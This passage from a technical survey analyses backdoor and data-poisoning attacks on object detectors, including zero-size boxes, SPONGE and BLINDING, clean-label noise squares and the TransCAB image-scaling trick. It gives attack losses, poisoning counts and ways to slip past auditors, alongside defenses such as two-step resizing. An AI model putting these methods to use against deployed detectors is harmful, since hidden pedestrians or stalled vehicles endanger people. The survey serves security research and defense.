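The disappearance attacks on people and cars each hide one class of object. An untargeted attack hides anything that carries the trigger, and some later attacks ruin the detector's output for the whole scene with one trigger anywhere in view. These attacks often reduce the detector's mAP on triggered images to close to zero, but in the untargeted attack, far fewer objects disappear than that score suggests.

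### Boxes with no width or height

In *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (2022), Luo and colleagues assume an attacker who can only alter training data. The attacker picks objects at random, whatever their class, pastes a white patch in the centre of each one and changes its annotation:

[x, y, w, h, c] becomes [x, y, 0, 0, c]

Here (x, y) is the centre of the box, w and h are its width and height, and c is its class. The patch is a tenth of the width and height of the object's box. They altered 5% of COCO's training images and tested with a digital trigger on every object. Besides Faster R-CNN, they attacked Sparse R-CNN, which starts from learned proposals instead of anchors, and TOOD, a one-stage detector. The table gives mAP.

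| Detector | Clean model, triggered images | Backdoored model, clean images | Backdoored model, triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 35.2 | 36.9 | 10.6 |
| Sparse R-CNN | 35.7 | 39.0 | 7.7 |
| TOOD | 39.2 | 41.1 | 13.5 |

The trigger's appearance hardly mattered, as Faster R-CNN's mAP on triggered images was between 8.8 and 10.6 with all four patterns. The object's size mattered more, with medium-sized objects losing 79% to 86% of their average precision and small ones losing 61% to 64%. On an object 30 pixels across, the patch is only 3 pixels wide, so the detector may often fail to detect it.

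For the physical test with a printed patch, Luo and colleagues used an iPhone and the backdoored Sparse R-CNN, and gave only example pictures.

### What the zero-size boxes do

A zero-size box still specifies a class and a position for an object with no area, rather than marking the region as empty. This may explain the duplicate and stray boxes that lowered mAP in the 2026 re-test.

Dunnett and colleagues therefore also tried a variant that deletes the boxes of triggered objects. The table shows the share of objects that each version hid. The physical tests use photographs of real traffic signs with a real trigger on them.

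| Test | Annotation | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, digital trigger | Zero size | 29% | 44% | 98% | Not tested |
| COCO, digital trigger | Deleted | 35% | 40% | 97% | Not tested |
| Traffic signs, digital trigger | Zero size | 62% | 4% | 28% | 65% |
| Traffic signs, digital trigger | Deleted | 59% | 4% | 94% | 65% |
| Traffic signs, physical trigger | Zero size | 15% | 0.5% | 27% | 38% |
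| Traffic signs, physical trigger | Deleted | 15% | 0.5% | 70% | 36% |

Deleting the boxes made a large difference only for DINO on traffic signs. On the other detectors both versions were unreliable, so the odd annotations can't be the main problem. Dunnett and colleagues suspect that the few background predictions that fall on a hidden object contribute little to the total error, because a detector makes a vast number of them for every image. Their attack, BadDet+, penalises those few directly and hid 60% to 85% of the physical signs.

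The sign tests in the table use triggers in fixed positions. With digital triggers at random positions in training and testing, the zero-size version fell from 62% to 33% on FCOS and from 65% to 23% on YOLOv5.

Zero-size boxes also damaged Faster R-CNN on ordinary images. In the re-test its clean mAP was 20.4, compared with 36.6 when the boxes were deleted and 37.0 without a backdoor. Part of the low score on triggered images is therefore due to the detector working badly even without the trigger. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, clean mAP fell by only half a point.

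The poisoning rate may explain some of that discrepancy, because Dunnett and colleagues describe 25% as the original setting, but the 2022 paper gives 5%. The software may explain more of it. For each annotated box, Faster R-CNN labels the anchor with the highest IoU "object". A box without area has an IoU of zero with every anchor, so all the anchors tie, and a program that followed the rule literally would label every anchor in the image "object".

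### One trigger for the whole scene

In *Detector Collapse* (2024), a single trigger anywhere in the picture, rather than one on each object, is supposed to make the detector's whole output useless. One version, SPONGE, fills the output with false boxes, while the other, BLINDING, empties it.

The attacker controls training and implants the backdoor by adding an extra loss on the 10% of images that contain a trigger, leaving every annotation unchanged. In the main experiments, the trigger is a half-strength chessboard with an eighth of the image's width and height.

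SPONGE's extra loss has three terms:

L_SPONGE = −0.6 · L_obj + 0.3 · L_cls + 0.1 · L_box

L_obj sums the probability that each region of the image contains an object. Its minus sign makes training raise these probabilities, so patches of road and sky become candidates. Removing this term weakened the attack more than removing any other.

Most of the new candidates would still score too low to pass the confidence threshold. L_cls is supposed to raise their class probabilities. The published formula is the average of

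−log(1 − b_c)

over a selected set of candidate boxes, where b_c is a box's class probability. This can't be right as printed. The formula gives 0.1 for a class probability of 0.1 and 2.3 for a probability of 0.9, so minimising it would make the boxes less confident. The sign is probably a misprint, since the surrounding text and the results both describe confident false boxes.

L_box is the average of (w · h / S)², where w and h are a box's width and height and S is the size of the image. Minimising it shrinks the boxes, so they overlap less and NMS keeps more of them. The two boxes on the woman in the street photograph, 20 pixels apart, had an IoU of 0.67, so NMS deleted one. If both shrink to a quarter of their width and height around the same centres, the IoU drops to 0.11 and both survive.

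The same term also spoils correct detections. A box with the right centre but half the right width and height has an IoU of 0.25 with the true box, so the predicted box counts as a false positive and the object as missed.

### How BLINDING empties the output

BLINDING uses L_obj with the opposite sign, so that training pushes every region of a triggered image towards background. A second term spreads each object's class probabilities as evenly as possible by maximising their entropy:

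H(p) = −Σ p_c · log p_c, summed over all classes c

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. With COCO's 80 classes, an even spread gives each class a probability of 1.25%, far below any usual threshold.

The two terms reinforce each other in detectors that multiply objectness by class probability. Suppose a person normally has an objectness of 0.9 and a "person" probability of 0.95, for a score of 0.86. If the trigger lowers these to 0.4 and 0.3, the score is 0.12. Neither change alone would bring it below 0.25.

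*Detector Collapse* derives the entropy term from a slightly different goal. It first defines dispersion by counting the labels the detector gives to all objects of one true class. Gradient descent can't optimize these counts because they change in whole-number steps, so the paper uses the entropy of each object's class probabilities instead. A detector that confidently labelled some people as dogs and others as chairs would have high dispersion but low entropy, because entropy is high only when the probabilities for each object are spread across classes.

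### Balancing the clean and attack losses

The attacker also wants the detector to work normally without the trigger, so training minimises

α₁ · L_attack + α₂ · L_clean

If α₁ is too large, accuracy on clean images suffers and the victim may reject the model. If it is too small, the backdoor does not form. The best balance also shifts during training. *Detector Collapse* therefore recalculates the weights with the multiple gradient descent algorithm, which solves

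min ‖α₁ · g₁ + α₂ · g₂‖², with α₁ + α₂ = 1 and neither weight negative

Here g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two losses, each pointing in the direction in which its loss rises fastest. The solution is the shortest vector that is a weighted average of g₁ and g₂. A small step in the opposite direction lowers both losses, unless the vector is zero, in which case no step can improve both.

If g₁ is ten times as long as g₂ and at right angles to it, a small step with equal weights would lower the attack loss 100 times as much as the clean loss. The algorithm instead gives the attack loss a weight of 1/101 and the clean loss a weight of 100/101, so both fall by the same amount.

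### Accuracy with and without the trigger

The table gives mAP for each detector, with one digital trigger at a random position in every triggered image.

| Detector and dataset | Clean model, triggered | SPONGE, clean images | SPONGE, triggered | BLINDING, clean images | BLINDING, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 33.2 | 35.8 | 0.4 | 36.0 | 6.6 |
| YOLOv5, COCO | 32.6 | 34.5 | 2.1 | 34.1 | 8.5 |
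| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 46.6 | 47.9 | 0.6 | 48.2 | 11.1 |
| YOLOv5, VOC | 50.3 | 50.4 | 3.6 | 50.1 | 13.5 |

On clean images the backdoors cost between 0.8 and 2.6 points, which a customer could easily overlook.

BLINDING does not blind the detector completely. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the backdoored YOLOv5 had an mAP of 28.4 on triggered VOC images. Average precision can't exceed the share of objects found, so the detector must still have found at least 28% of them, averaged over classes and counting low-scoring boxes. The share could be much higher, because errors other than missed objects also lower mAP. *Detector Collapse* concludes that most objects vanish, but it reports no count, and the 2026 re-tests by Dunnett and colleagues did not include either attack.

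The comparison with earlier attacks is also uneven. On Faster R-CNN and COCO, the best earlier attack reduced mAP to 11.7, while SPONGE reduced it to 0.4. But every test image contained a single trigger at a random place, and most of the earlier attacks only affect an object with the trigger on or near it.

### Slower processing

SPONGE also makes the detector slower. *Overload* (2023) describes two earlier attacks, Daedalus and Phantom Sponges, that flood NMS by altering the image when the detector is in use. SPONGE introduces the same weakness during training.

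The running time of NMS is roughly quadratic in the number of boxes, according to Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of attacks that slow models down. *Detector Collapse* attributes the delay to this running time but wrongly calls it "factorial". Comparing every pair among ten boxes takes 45 comparisons, whereas ten factorial is about 3.6 million. Quadratic growth is still enough for an attack, since 1,000 boxes that do not overlap need about 500,000 comparisons.

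The table shows the time per COCO image on an ordinary processor (CPU) and two graphics cards.

| Detector | Hardware | No attack | SPONGE | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | CPU | 99 ms | 691 ms | 7 times |
| YOLOv5 | RTX 3090 | 6.3 ms | 138 ms | 22 times |
| YOLOv5 | RTX 4090 | 5.1 ms | 114 ms | 22 times |
| Faster R-CNN | CPU | 1.9 s | 20.4 s | 11 times |
| Faster R-CNN | RTX 3090 | 94 ms | 864 ms | 9 times |
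| Faster R-CNN | RTX 4090 | 77 ms | 754 ms | 10 times |

A camera that takes 30 images a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one. On an RTX 3090, YOLOv5 normally finishes well within that time, but under attack it processes only about seven images a second. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 1.9 metres while YOLOv5 processes one triggered image, and 12 metres while Faster R-CNN processes one.

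According to Gu, Gao and colleagues, whether the delay causes a failure depends on how much spare time the system has, its existing limits and timeouts, whether delayed work piles up, and what the system does with a late result. A limit on the number of boxes would contain the delay only if it applied before NMS, because the detector has already done the work by the time boxes leave NMS. *Detector Collapse* does not report how many boxes SPONGE produced or which limits were active, so its slowdowns may not carry over to other software.

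Detectors without NMS should also resist this delay. A DETR model that always outputs 100 predictions can return at most 100 false boxes. However, an attack may still slow other parts of the system. *TrackFlood* (2026) shifts the attack from such detectors to the tracker, the program that follows objects from one video frame to the next.

### A basketball in front of the camera

For the physical tests, *Detector Collapse* used YOLOv5 trained on COCO, with four printed patterns and a real basketball as triggers. The camera was between 1 and 5 metres away, at angles from 15 to 165 degrees.

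Training for the real ball used more varied pictures. An image generator edited slightly different basketballs into the training photographs, so the attacker didn't have to photograph a ball in hundreds of scenes.

The table compares the printed chessboard with the real ball. Each test has five positions, which probably run from one side to the other in the angle test and from near to far in the distance test.

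| Position | Chessboard, by angle | Real ball, by angle | Chessboard, by distance | Real ball, by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 58% | 54% | 54% |
| 2 | 67% | 85% | 83% | 96% |
| 3 | 93% | 92% | 32% | 98% |
| 4 | 66% | 86% | 5% | 87% |
| 5 | 15% | 60% | 0% | 41% |

The ball outperforms a flat print only at greater distances or when the print doesn't face the camera. The varied training pictures may explain only part of this advantage, since a flat print seen at 15 degrees to its surface looks about a quarter of its normal width, while a ball looks round from every side. Testing a ball trained with a single fixed picture, or a print trained with varied ones, would have separated the effect of shape from that of training. The ball's own drop to about 60% at the outer angles is harder to explain by shape, so the background or lighting probably mattered too.

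The rates are also hard to interpret because *Detector Collapse* defines them as the share of successful attacks in 100 frames without saying what counts as a success or whether the backdoor was SPONGE or BLINDING. A single run of 100 frames could not produce the 58.45% printed for the first angle, so the figures are probably averages of several runs.

There is also no test with other balls. COCO has a "sports ball" class, so some of its ordinary photographs probably contain basketballs. A detector that failed whenever a basketball was in view would lose accuracy on those photographs and could fail near playgrounds.

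### Two attacks with digital triggers

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Twin Trigger Generative Networks for Backdoor Attacks against Object Detection*, also aimed for an empty output but planted the backdoor only by poisoning the training data. They covered whole training images with a pattern too faint to see and set every box in those images to zero width and height. At test time they used a different, visible pattern, so that discovering one trigger would not automatically reveal the other.

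A small network generates the faint pattern, and a smoothing step removes the fine detail that automated checks look for. To create the visible pattern, a second network minimises, among other terms, the average of

e^(w · h · p)

over all boxes that the backdoored detector returns, where w and h are a box's width and height and p is its confidence. Large, confident boxes dominate this average, so the network looks for a pattern that removes them. Li and colleagues describe the detector as something the attacker can only query. Ordinary gradient descent on this loss would also need access to the detector's weights, or a substitute model.

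The results depend heavily on the poisoning rate and the detector. The table shows recall (the share of real objects found) on COCO with the visible trigger.

| Poisoning rate | YOLOv5 | YOLOv7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean model) | 50% | 51% |
| 1% | 50% | 49% |
| 5% | 22% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 25% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Recall directly measures the share of objects detected, so these figures avoid the main weakness of the zero-size attack's original evaluation. However, they still make it look as if the detector outputs fewer boxes than it does. At a poisoning rate of 20%, YOLOv5 had a recall of 0.2% but an mAP of 16.4, which is impossible if both refer to the same boxes. The recall was probably measured at one confidence threshold, while mAP also includes lower-scoring boxes.

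AnywhereDoor, the attack by Lu and colleagues, lets the attacker choose the effect while the detector is running. For a detector with K classes it supports K² − K + 4 different effects, which is 384 on VOC and 6,324 on COCO. A separate trigger for each would overload the detector. Instead, the attacker fills in two lists of K zeros and ones, e_r for classes to remove and e_g for classes to generate, and two networks turn them into patterns that add up to the trigger:

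trigger = G_r(e_r) + G_g(e_g)

Marking "person" in the first list and "car" in the second relabels people as cars. Marking everything in the first and nothing in the second makes the detector miss every object. The detector needs to learn only K + 1 patterns of each kind, or 162 in total for COCO, and how they combine. Lu and colleagues also tried giving each effect its own BadNets-style trigger. With Faster R-CNN on VOC, this changed one chosen class into another 9.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the combined design.

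Hiding every object was the most reliable effect, with success rates of 95% to 99.9% on three detectors. Hiding one chosen class worked 86% to 98% of the time on VOC but only about 55% on COCO. The backdoor lowered mAP on clean images by 1.2 to 3.2 points.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Trigger | Tests with a real trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Training data | Patch on each object | Example pictures; 0.5–38% on signs in the 2026 re-test |
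| *Detector Collapse* | The whole training process | One pattern or ball anywhere in view | 27–52% for printed patterns, about 75% for a ball |
| Li and colleagues | Training data, plus queries to the trained detector | Pattern added to the image file | None |
| Lu and colleagues | The whole training process | Faint tile over the whole image file | None |

For the two attacks that were not tested physically, the attacker needs access to the system between the camera and the detector. An attacker with that access could often manage without a backdoor, for instance by erasing people from the video. The backdoor's advantage is that a faint pattern works on every frame, so the attacker doesn't have to edit individual objects.

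### Whether a total failure is easier to notice

A total failure is usually easier to notice than one missing person. Suppose a clean detector misses each object 20% of the time, independently of the others. In images of a street with eight objects, it will often miss one, but it will miss all eight only about three times in a million. A simple program could raise an alarm when the number of boxes changes from eight to none, or to several hundred, between one frame and the next.

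Glare or a dirty lens can also make a detector miss every object at once, so an owner may blame the camera for a BLINDING attack. BLINDING leaves no visible sign on a road with a single pedestrian, because the detector normally outputs no boxes for an empty road. SPONGE is easier to notice because the number of boxes and the processing time both jump.

*Event Burst Trigger* (2026) plants a backdoor that slows down a detector for event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole pictures. The attack annotates triggered regions with many heavily overlapping fake boxes. NMS deletes most of the resulting candidates, so the output stays close to normal while processing slows down. An owner who monitored only accuracy could miss this attack, but might catch it by also timing each frame.

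Even if the car detects the failure, it may not stop in time. At 50 kilometres per hour it travels 14 metres in the second it might take to raise an alarm and start braking. Stopping may also be what the attacker wants. If a delivery robot stops whenever its detector fails, anyone can stop it by showing it a basketball that triggers the backdoor.

The difference between hiding one object and disabling the whole detector probably matters most after an accident. If the recording shows every bounding box disappearing as a ball rolls into view, an investigator has an obvious lead. A single missed pedestrian looks like a mistake that clean detectors make every day, so an attacker who wants to use the backdoor more than once has good reason to hide only one person.

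## Poisoning the training set with wrong or correct annotations

An attacker who only supplies training data cannot change the loss function or choose the detector, and the poisoned images have to get past anyone who checks them. Deleting a bounding box is fairly safe because annotators often overlook objects, but a false class label is easier to notice. Some attacks avoid both risks by using images whose annotations look correct. In the attack that needed the fewest, 20 such images in a training set of 14,041 were enough to hide the wearer of a T-shirt in about 90% of video frames.

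### Missing boxes and false labels

Many objects in public datasets have no boxes. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people re-annotate four datasets. Several annotators searched each image for objects, others drew the boxes, and at least 11 people judged the class of each object. The table compares the new annotations with the original ones, with figures given as percentages of the original number of boxes. An error counts as "clear" if the object is at least 40 pixels tall and agreement on its class is at least 80%.

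| Dataset | Missing boxes | Clear missing boxes | Wrong classes | Clear wrong classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (validation images) | 44.1% | 7.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| KITTI | 57.4% | 2.4% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Cityscapes | 8.4% | 3.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| PASCAL VOC | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

COCO and KITTI have many missing boxes partly because their annotators deliberately treated some crowds and regions as a whole, but oversights are common too. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), an earlier re-check of KITTI's pedestrians, found 228 with no box and 156 with an inaccurate one.

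Ma and colleagues mixed about 500 pictures of a person wearing a particular shirt, with no bounding box around the wearer, into about 14,000 VOC images. VOC has 761 clear missing boxes in 11,540 images, so those 14,000 images probably lacked about 900 boxes before the attack. The attack increases that number by roughly half, which nobody would notice without counting. The pattern is more suspicious than the number, since all the additional people without boxes wear the same shirt. An auditor who fixes omissions one at a time might never see the pattern, but would still defeat the attack, because the detector learns nothing harmful from a wearer with a box.

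In the relabelling attacks of Chan and colleagues, nearly a quarter of all objects other than people end up labelled "person". False labels are much rarer in ordinary data. Penquitt and colleagues estimated, from a sample checked by experts, that 1.4% of VOC's original labels were wrong. An auditor who checked 20 random non-person objects in the poisoned set would expect to find four or five labelled "person".

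A reviewer would reject the label "person" on a bus, but a tired one might accept the wrong number on a small speed-limit sign, because reviewers tend to accept a label that is already there. Penquitt and colleagues compared judgements made with and without a suggested class. The suggestion raised that class's share of the votes by 17 percentage points for COCO's kitchen objects and by 7 points for VOC, but did not raise it for KITTI.

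Other false annotations are easy to find. Anyone who opens the image can see that a "person" box on bare road is wrong. The zero-size boxes of Luo and colleagues are even easier to find, because a simple program can list every box with no width.

### Automatic checks

Few buyers will look at 100,000 images, so they need software to pick out the suspicious ones. A simple method runs an existing detector over the dataset and lists its most confident detections that match no annotation. Penquitt and colleagues tested this method on real annotation errors. On VOC, it found 54% of them, and 37% of the items it flagged were errors. Three more elaborate methods did worse, although such methods had done well in earlier tests with artificial errors.

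These figures probably understate how well the simple method would find a person whose annotation was deleted. Most objects that annotators miss by accident are small or partly hidden, which makes them hard for detectors too, whereas someone wearing the shirt close to the camera should be near the top of the list. The method only works if the checking detector is clean, because one with the same backdoor would miss the people the auditor is looking for.

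*AutoDetect* searches the images for pasted patches and does not use the annotations. It trains an autoencoder to compress and reconstruct ordinary photographs. This network reconstructs unfamiliar patterns badly. *AutoDetect* averages the reconstruction error over small windows and flags an image if the window with the highest error is far outside the normal range. Its AUROC, the chance that a random poisoned image gets a higher score than a random clean one, was 0.94 to 0.97 on three datasets. The patch and the window were the same size in this test, which may have helped.

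Such a score is more useful when the attacker has altered more images. A program with an AUROC of 0.965 might flag 90% of poisoned images and 10% of clean ones. If 1,500 of 5,000 images contain a patch, it flags 1,350 of those and 350 clean images, and the owner sees the problem immediately. If only 20 of 14,000 images are poisoned, it flags 18 of those and about 1,400 clean images. It would also be unlikely to flag a photograph of a real shirt, which contains no pasted patch.

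### When a triggered object overlaps another

Deleting a box causes the same conflict between overlapping objects as changing a label. Suppose a woman and a man each fill a box 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the man stands 60 pixels to her right. If the attacker covers the woman's box with a faint pattern and deletes her box from the annotations, the pattern also covers 40% of the man's box, which is still annotated.

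Shin applies the same chaining rule here as in relabelling and removes the man's box too. If he is leaning on a bicycle, the bicycle also loses its box, even if it is far from the woman. Someone who only supplies data could also follow this rule.

The rule makes poisoning easier to notice in crowded scenes. A chain that starts with one shopper in a market can run through the whole crowd, and a busy photograph without a single box is hard to mistake for an oversight. The detector may also hide someone standing close to the person the attacker wants to hide, because its poisoned images never show a person who is partly covered by the pattern but still has a box. Shin's success rate would not reveal this, because it is calculated only from objects that carry a trigger.

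A small trigger, such as the cartoon bear on a shirt, causes less conflict because it rarely falls inside a bystander's box. With the bear as the trigger, Ma and colleagues' detectors still found the people around the wearer.

### What a poisoning rate counts

Poisoning rates look comparable across papers but often measure different things.

| Attack | Rate | Share of | What changes in each image |
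|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, generation | 10% | Images | One trigger and one false box |
| Chan and colleagues, relabelling | 30% | Images | The label of every object that is not a person |
| Chan and colleagues, disappearance | 20% | Images | Every person |
| Luo and colleagues' attack in the 2026 re-test | 25% | Objects | Varies |
| Dunnett and colleagues | 50% | Images | One object |

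An average COCO image contains seven objects, so altering one object in half of the images changes about 7% of all objects, while altering every object in those images changes 50%. When the poisoning rate is counted in objects instead, a low rate can still affect most images. If an attacker alters 25% of objects at random and every image has seven suitable ones, 87% of the images contain at least one altered object (1 − 0.75⁷). An auditor would then have a chance of seeing the attack in most images.

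When Dunnett and colleagues repeated the relabelling attack of Chan and colleagues, they altered one object per image instead of all of them. At the same nominal poisoning rate, the detector therefore had fewer poisoned objects to learn from than in the original attack, which affects how to read the re-test results. Even a rate of 100% leaves most objects in a crowded image unaltered.

The number of poisoned images matters more than the poisoning rate to an attacker who has to produce them. A rate of 5% means about 5,900 images on COCO but 250 on VOC 2007.

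### More poison is not a reliable fix

Dunnett and colleagues tested whether an attacker who doesn't control training can compensate by poisoning more data. They used traffic signs with a small blue square at random positions. At the usual poisoning rate, deleting the signs' boxes hid 28% of the signs from FCOS, 4% from Faster R-CNN and 17% from YOLOv5. Higher rates hid more signs but also lowered accuracy on clean images. On FCOS, no rate came close to the 84% that their own attack achieved by adding a loss term.

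Their conclusion that disappearance attacks need control of training goes further than the evidence. Deleting the same boxes hid 87% of the signs from DINO, a transformer detector. The T-shirt backdoor also worked in over 97% of video frames on three detectors with poisoned data alone. That attack hid only one class and used a large, distinctive trigger, whereas the blue square was at most 24 pixels wide and had to hide every kind of sign. Poisoned data alone therefore seems unreliable mainly for small triggers that have to work on many kinds of object.

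*AutoDetect* found a similar trade-off for global relabelling on pictures of military vehicles. Without poisoning, YOLOv10 had a clean F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 94.9. With 20% of the images poisoned, it scored 88 to 92, but at most 10% of the attacks worked. With 40% poisoned, 37% to 50% of the attacks worked, and the F1 score fell to 65 to 77. The dataset had only 1,456 images and three classes. With so many tanks labelled as trucks, the detector partly learned to label tanks as trucks even without the patch.

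### Teaching the trigger with correct annotations

The attacks so far need false annotations, and the one by Zhao and colleagues changes only the annotations. In *Attacking by Aligning*, Cheng and colleagues instead alter only the images and keep every box and label correct.

To make objects disappear, the attacker pastes five small squares of coloured noise onto the background of each poisoned image, without touching any annotated object or overlapping the squares. Ordinary training treats everything outside the boxes as background, so the detector learns to associate the noise with background. At test time, the attacker puts the square in the middle of a person or a car, and the detector's confidence there drops. The attack works on any class because training never linked the square to a particular one.

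The hair-dryer attack, with its squares inside the boxes of real objects, uses the same principle to invent objects.

It is a little surprising that the disappearance version works, because a trained detector can classify a square on a lawn as background from the grass alone and gains almost nothing by learning about the square. The detector probably learns to link the square with background early in training, before it recognises grass or anything else, when a bright pattern that never belongs to an object is one of the easiest clues available. This fits the finding that the attack already works well on YOLOv3 after one pass through the training data.

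The table gives the results on COCO with digital triggers. Cheng and colleagues tested only objects that the detector had found without the trigger and that were at least five times as wide and tall as the square.

| Detector | Images altered | Objects hidden | Hidden from a clean detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 10% | 93.5% | 6.6% |
| YOLOv8 | 10% | 85.9% | 2.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 77.0% | 2.5% |
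| DETR | 100% | 50.7% | 1.6% |

Their abstract reports a success rate of more than 92% with 5% of the images poisoned, but that figure (92.6%) is for YOLOv3 only. With 1% poisoned, the rate on YOLOv3 was 43.9%. For Faster R-CNN and DETR, they altered every training image, which someone who contributes only part of a dataset cannot do.

Where the attack worked, it also transferred to another dataset and persisted after retraining. A COCO-trained detector missed 97.5% of triggered objects in BDD100K, a dataset of driving scenes, again with digital triggers. Retraining on 21,000 clean images left the attack's success rate above 90%.

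The 2026 re-test by Dunnett and colleagues found weaker results. Scaling the trigger to the object lowered the success rate to 33% on FCOS and 32% on DINO, much as it did on Faster R-CNN. Training with background squares of varied sizes raised these rates to 55% and 80%. However, clean mAP on DINO fell to 38.5, compared with 50.4 without a backdoor, so a buyer would probably reject that model. The re-test did not include YOLOv3 or YOLOv8, so the best original results remain untested with scaled triggers.

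*Mirage* points out that poisoned images of this kind pass a check of whether labels match the content. Inspecting the images themselves might still expose them, because five squares of coloured noise on a photograph look odd and are what a patch scanner would search for. An attacker can make the squares half transparent, which barely reduced the success rate on YOLOv3, from 99.5% to 98.7%, but Cheng and colleagues tested this only with every training image poisoned.

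### An image that changes when it shrinks

*TransCAB* (2022, revised 2023), largely by the group behind the T-shirt videos, presents an attack meant to survive both kinds of check. The attacker knows that some buyers inspect their data. For example, the curators of one dataset, FLIC, outsourced annotation to online workers and then examined the images by hand.

The attack exploits the automatic resizing of training images. A phone photograph may be thousands of pixels wide, while YOLOv4 often takes an input of 416 by 416, so the training software shrinks it. Common shrinking methods calculate each pixel of the small image from only a few pixels of the large one. By altering mainly those pixels, an attacker can control what the small image shows while leaving the full-size photograph looking normal. An auditor who checks only the full-size photograph would see a street with a bicycle, while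 the detector trains on an image of the same street with a man in the trigger shirt and no bounding box around him.

The more the image shrinks, the better the alterations are disguised. They were hard to see when the photograph was five times as large as the network's input, but at three times, a faint outline of the wearer was visible on close inspection.

The annotations in *TransCAB* are correct only for the image the auditor sees. The detector receives only the small image, and for that image *TransCAB* is an ordinary missing-box attack. It needs far fewer images than the noise squares, probably because each poisoned image shows the detector exactly what to ignore.

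Feature collision, an older way to poison a training set while keeping the labels correct, alters an image until a network's features for it match those of a different class. The attacker needs to know which network will extract the features, and the method fails if the victim trains that network from scratch. An attack that exploits image shrinking instead depends only on the input size and the scaling method, which most users leave at their defaults.

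### Why the rest of the scene has to match

In image classification, the attacker can hide any picture inside any other picture, because the label applies to the whole image. In object detection, every object has its own box, and the same coordinates have to fit both the large image and the small one hidden inside it. If the large image shows a kitchen and the small one a street, the box around the fridge lands on a random part of the street.

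*TransCAB* therefore starts from the photograph with the shirt wearer and makes a clean replica, which is the same scene without him. He could step aside for a second photograph, but *TransCAB* reports that it was easier to erase him with an online retouching tool that fills the gap with background. The bicycle is then in the same place in both versions, so its box is correct in both.

For relabelling, the replica shows an object of the attacker's chosen class, in this case a dining table, where the wearer stood. The auditor sees a table labelled "dining table", but after the image is shrunk, the same box and label are on the wearer.

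The team also tried the attack with randomly chosen large images. Relabelling failed almost completely, because the "dining table" box hardly ever landed on the wearer. Hiding him still worked about as well as before, since a random box seldom landed on him either. But the other people and objects in the small image had no correct boxes, so the detector also learned to ignore bystanders and bicycles whenever the shirt was in view. The replica is therefore essential for relabelling, and when hiding the wearer, it limits the effect to him.

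### Twenty images

The team tested the backdoors on 16 videos of real scenes, using the real shirt as the trigger. When 20 of the 14,041 training images (0.14%) were poisoned, YOLOv4 failed to detect the wearer in more than 80% of frames on average, and its accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

With so few images, the success rate depends heavily on which ones are chosen. Two sets of 20 random images gave success rates of 59% and 94%. In the better set, most wearers faced the camera and the images were spread more evenly over six kinds of scene. Three sets that followed this pattern averaged 90%, 94% and 91%, though rates for individual videos went as low as 52%.

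The evidence for this selection rule is a bit weak. One of the three sets has the same average as the better random set (94.26%), so it may be the set the team derived the rule from. The test videos also cover six kinds of scene, apparently the same six. An attacker who doesn't know where the camera will be can't match the poisoned images to its surroundings, and might do worse.

The team describes its poisoned images as transferable between detectors. The table shows the results of training a second detector on the same images.

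| Poisoned images | Input size | Detector | Wearer missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 416 | YOLOv4 | 91.6% |
| The same 20 | 416 | YOLOv3 | 86.4% |
| 20 | 512 | YOLOv4 | 95.2% |
| The same 20 | 512 | CenterNet | 36.1% |
| 28 | 512 | CenterNet | 83.6% |
| The same 28 | 512 | YOLOv4 | 99.0% |

"Transfer" is a slightly misleading word here, because nothing in the poisoned images depends on the detector. They work on any detector with the right input size and scaling method, though CenterNet needs more of them than YOLOv4. With 70 poisoned images, both detectors missed the wearer in about 98% of frames.

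The detectors rank differently for relabelling. Faster R-CNN classified the wearer as a dining table in about 93% of cases after 20 images, while CenterNet stayed below 80% even with 70. The team suggests that a few mislabelled objects have more influence on Faster R-CNN because it trains on a more balanced mix of objects and background. *TransCAB* gives no disappearance result for Faster R-CNN, on which the plain T-shirt attack had mostly failed without changes to training.

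### Stopping the shrinking trick

The team reports that a published tool for finding such images did badly on a test of 34 poisoned and 34 ordinary images. One of its checks shrinks an image, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original. The two differ greatly if the hidden picture is completely different, but with a clean replica they look similar because only the area around the wearer differs. Another check, which compares the image with a filtered copy, missed all 34 poisoned images.

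The result is less bleak for an auditor checking a whole dataset. With an adjusted threshold, the shrink-and-enlarge check caught 19 poisoned images and raised no false alarms. The auditor doesn't have to catch every poisoned image, since finding one is reason enough to distrust the supplier. However, with zero false alarms in 34 images, the true rate could still be as high as 8%, which would produce more than 1,000 false alarms in a dataset of 14,000 images.

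Image size can also help identify poisoned images. A poisoned image five times as wide as a 416-pixel input is 2,080 pixels wide. It would stand out in VOC, where photographs are at most 500 pixels wide, but not in a dataset of phone pictures.

Prevention is easier than detection. One of the two steps the team suggests is choosing an input size other than the common defaults, because an image prepared for 416 pixels does not show the wearer properly at another size. The attacker can respond by preparing separate images for each common size. YOLOv4 has three, so about 60 images would cover them all, but they would not cover an unusual size.

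The user can also shrink each image in two steps, going to a random intermediate size before the final one. The attacker then cannot predict which pixels will affect the final image, and the team confirmed in experiments that this destroys the hidden picture. The intermediate width and height should not be whole multiples of the final ones, because the attack occasionally survives when they are. The random scaling that many training programs already apply may not stop the attack. The team's own training included it and the attack still worked, presumably because the scaling came after the first shrinking.

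Auditors can also inspect the images at the size the detector receives, with the boxes drawn on. They would then see the man in the blue shirt, but they might take his missing box for an ordinary annotation mistake, since missing boxes are the most common kind of error in any dataset. Comparing each image at its original size and at the detector's size is safer, because an ordinary annotation mistake cannot make a man appear when the image shrinks.

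## Getting printed patterns and everyday objects to work in real scenes

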